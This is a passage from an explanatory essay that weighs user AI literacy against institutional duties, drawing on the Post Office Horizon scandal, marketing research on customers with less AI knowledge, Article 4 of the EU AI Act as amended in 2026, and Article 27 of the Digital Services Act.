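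The Post Office was contesting the first appeal over Capture, an accounting system that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a campaigner, told the Lords that Capture's program was wrong and relied on corrupted floppy disks. He said the Post Office was still "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong" (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*). The woman whose conviction was under appeal had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

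### Educating users or regulating institutions

Some people would respond to failures like these by teaching users to question algorithms and contest their output. Others would put the responsibility on developers, regulators and the organisations that use the software (deployers).

Users know things that no developer does. If software misreads Nadia's income, she is best placed to notice, and a subpostmaster knows whether she counted the cash correctly. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who never suspects a mistake. Regulators need complaints to know where to look, and the subpostmasters' own legal action exposed Horizon's faults after the institutions responsible had failed to fix them. Education also helps users with many systems at once, including those that no regulator has examined yet. The experiments in which a few sentences of warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence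 suggest that education need not be expensive.

The case against relying on user education starts with what users cannot see, such as the bank's refusal rates for groups A and B. A thousand applicants could each spend an hour learning about algorithms and still not know whether the bank treated the groups equally. An analyst with access to the records could compare repayment by group in an afternoon. The bank also chose the software and can change it. Relying on education makes the people with the least information and power responsible for finding other people's mistakes, and makes it easier to blame them when they don't.

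More information does not always make people better able to object. The people Schmude and colleagues interviewed became more confident in their decisions after getting answers to their questions, but they still had difficulty finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to leave the understanding to someone else. That can be sensible, as when a patient relies on a medicines regulator, but only if someone competent has checked. Even people who understand algorithms may decide that complaining is pointless.

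The two positions conflict less once mistakes are separated by who can see them. A user can often spot a wrong income or an insulting search suggestion, and education may help her do so and know where to complain. Only someone with records on many people can detect a difference in refusal rates, so the duty to look for it has to fall on the bank or a regulator with access to its records.

Horizon falls between these cases. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall that made no sense to her, but she needed the Post Office's records to show what had caused it. Education would not have given her those records, but a properly enforced duty to disclose them could have.

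Horizon also shows the danger of relying on institutions alone. The Post Office was state-owned and had every opportunity to check its own system. When an organisation has a duty to look for mistakes but loses money or reputation by finding them, independent auditors need the power to check its work, and there need to be penalties for concealing what an audit would have found.

### What firms gain from customers who know less

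Companies may have a commercial reason not to educate their customers. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary of their research for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel suggest that businesses selling to customers who know less about AI can emphasise how awe-inspiring it is. Advertisements might show it generating lifelike images, analysing complex patterns or offering "empathetic care". For professionals and experts, they suggest emphasising transparency and accuracy instead.

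If companies followed this advice, the customers least likely to ask how a system works would also be told the least about it. Tully and colleagues expect AI to seem less magical as people learn more about it, so education could even reduce a company's sales. They want teaching that improves understanding "without eroding the excitement" that draws people to AI. Teachers with no product to sell might accept some loss of excitement.

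Tully and colleagues also warn that customers who see AI as magical may be vulnerable to misuse or misrepresentation and may overestimate what it can do, so they recommend clear messages about its limits. Their own research casts some doubt on the worry about overestimation, because less literate people did not rate AI as more capable and sometimes rated it as less capable. A greater danger may be that people adopt a system despite their doubts because the advertising appeals to their sense of wonder and gives little information about the system's accuracy or fairness.

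The size of the incentive is uncertain, because Tully and colleagues found weak to moderate links among individuals and did not measure profits. The executives they surveyed were also planning to target more literate customers. But the research gives companies a reason to reconsider, and a company that misled less literate customers might see only good sales and satisfied users.

### What EU law requires

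European Union rules reflect both positions. Article 4 of the AI Act is about literacy, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain how they recommend content.

#### Article 4 of the AI Act

Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage companies to do so. The final version weakens the companies' duty but keeps it. The European Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

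Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guide from a German regulator, sets out the current text of the law. Companies that develop AI systems or use them in their work must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. Companies must consider what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The law does not require a standard course, certificate or AI officer, although Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

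The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the knowledge of "affected persons", but the duty in Article 4 does not cover them. A European bank would have to support its loan officers' learning, but not Nadia's. She might benefit indirectly if a trained officer noticed that the software was harder on group B, or knew when to overrule it.

Horizon shows how limited that protection could be. It was ordinary accounting software in a country now outside the EU, but a similar duty would probably have covered subpostmasters, who operated the system for the Post Office. They could have taken an excellent course on software errors and still lacked the records they needed in court.

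There is little evidence yet of what Article 4 achieves. The amended text had been in force for only about four months by the start of December 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that companies record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, and check whether it met its aims. Attendance records alone won't show whether staff got better at recognising wrong or unfair output.

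Other parts of the AI Act place duties directly on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include much of the software used in hiring and lending. The same amending law delayed many of these duties until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law also extended companies' legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. That could matter to people like Nadia, because a bank that does not know which applicants belong to which group cannot compare how its software treats those groups.

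#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 protects users of online platforms more directly. Article 27 requires platforms that recommend content to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main factors behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others. They must also describe any options users have to change these factors. Most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms must also offer at least one way of recommending content that is not based on profiling the user.

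Karin could learn from these terms what affects her recommendations besides the videos she watches, and perhaps how to change them. But she would have to open the terms and conditions first, which few people do. She also could not learn from a list of the main factors whether YouTube treats gardening channels run by men and by women equally. The duty in Article 27 therefore does more to help users get recommendations they like than to help them discover unfairness to others.

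The Act addresses group unfairness mainly through duties on the largest platforms. These platforms must assess whether their services put fundamental rights at risk, including the right not to be discriminated against, take steps to reduce serious risks, and submit to independent audits. These duties could protect both the people who make videos and the people who watch them, even if neither group understands the algorithm. They do not help Nadia, because her bank is not an online platform.

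We also lack good evidence that Article 27 has made users more likely to notice or contest unfair recommendations. *Behind the Feed* found that users could seldom check what platforms told them, but it did not compare platforms before and after the law took effect. A before-and-after comparison of complaints would be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that recommendations had become less fair or that users had become better at noticing unfair ones.
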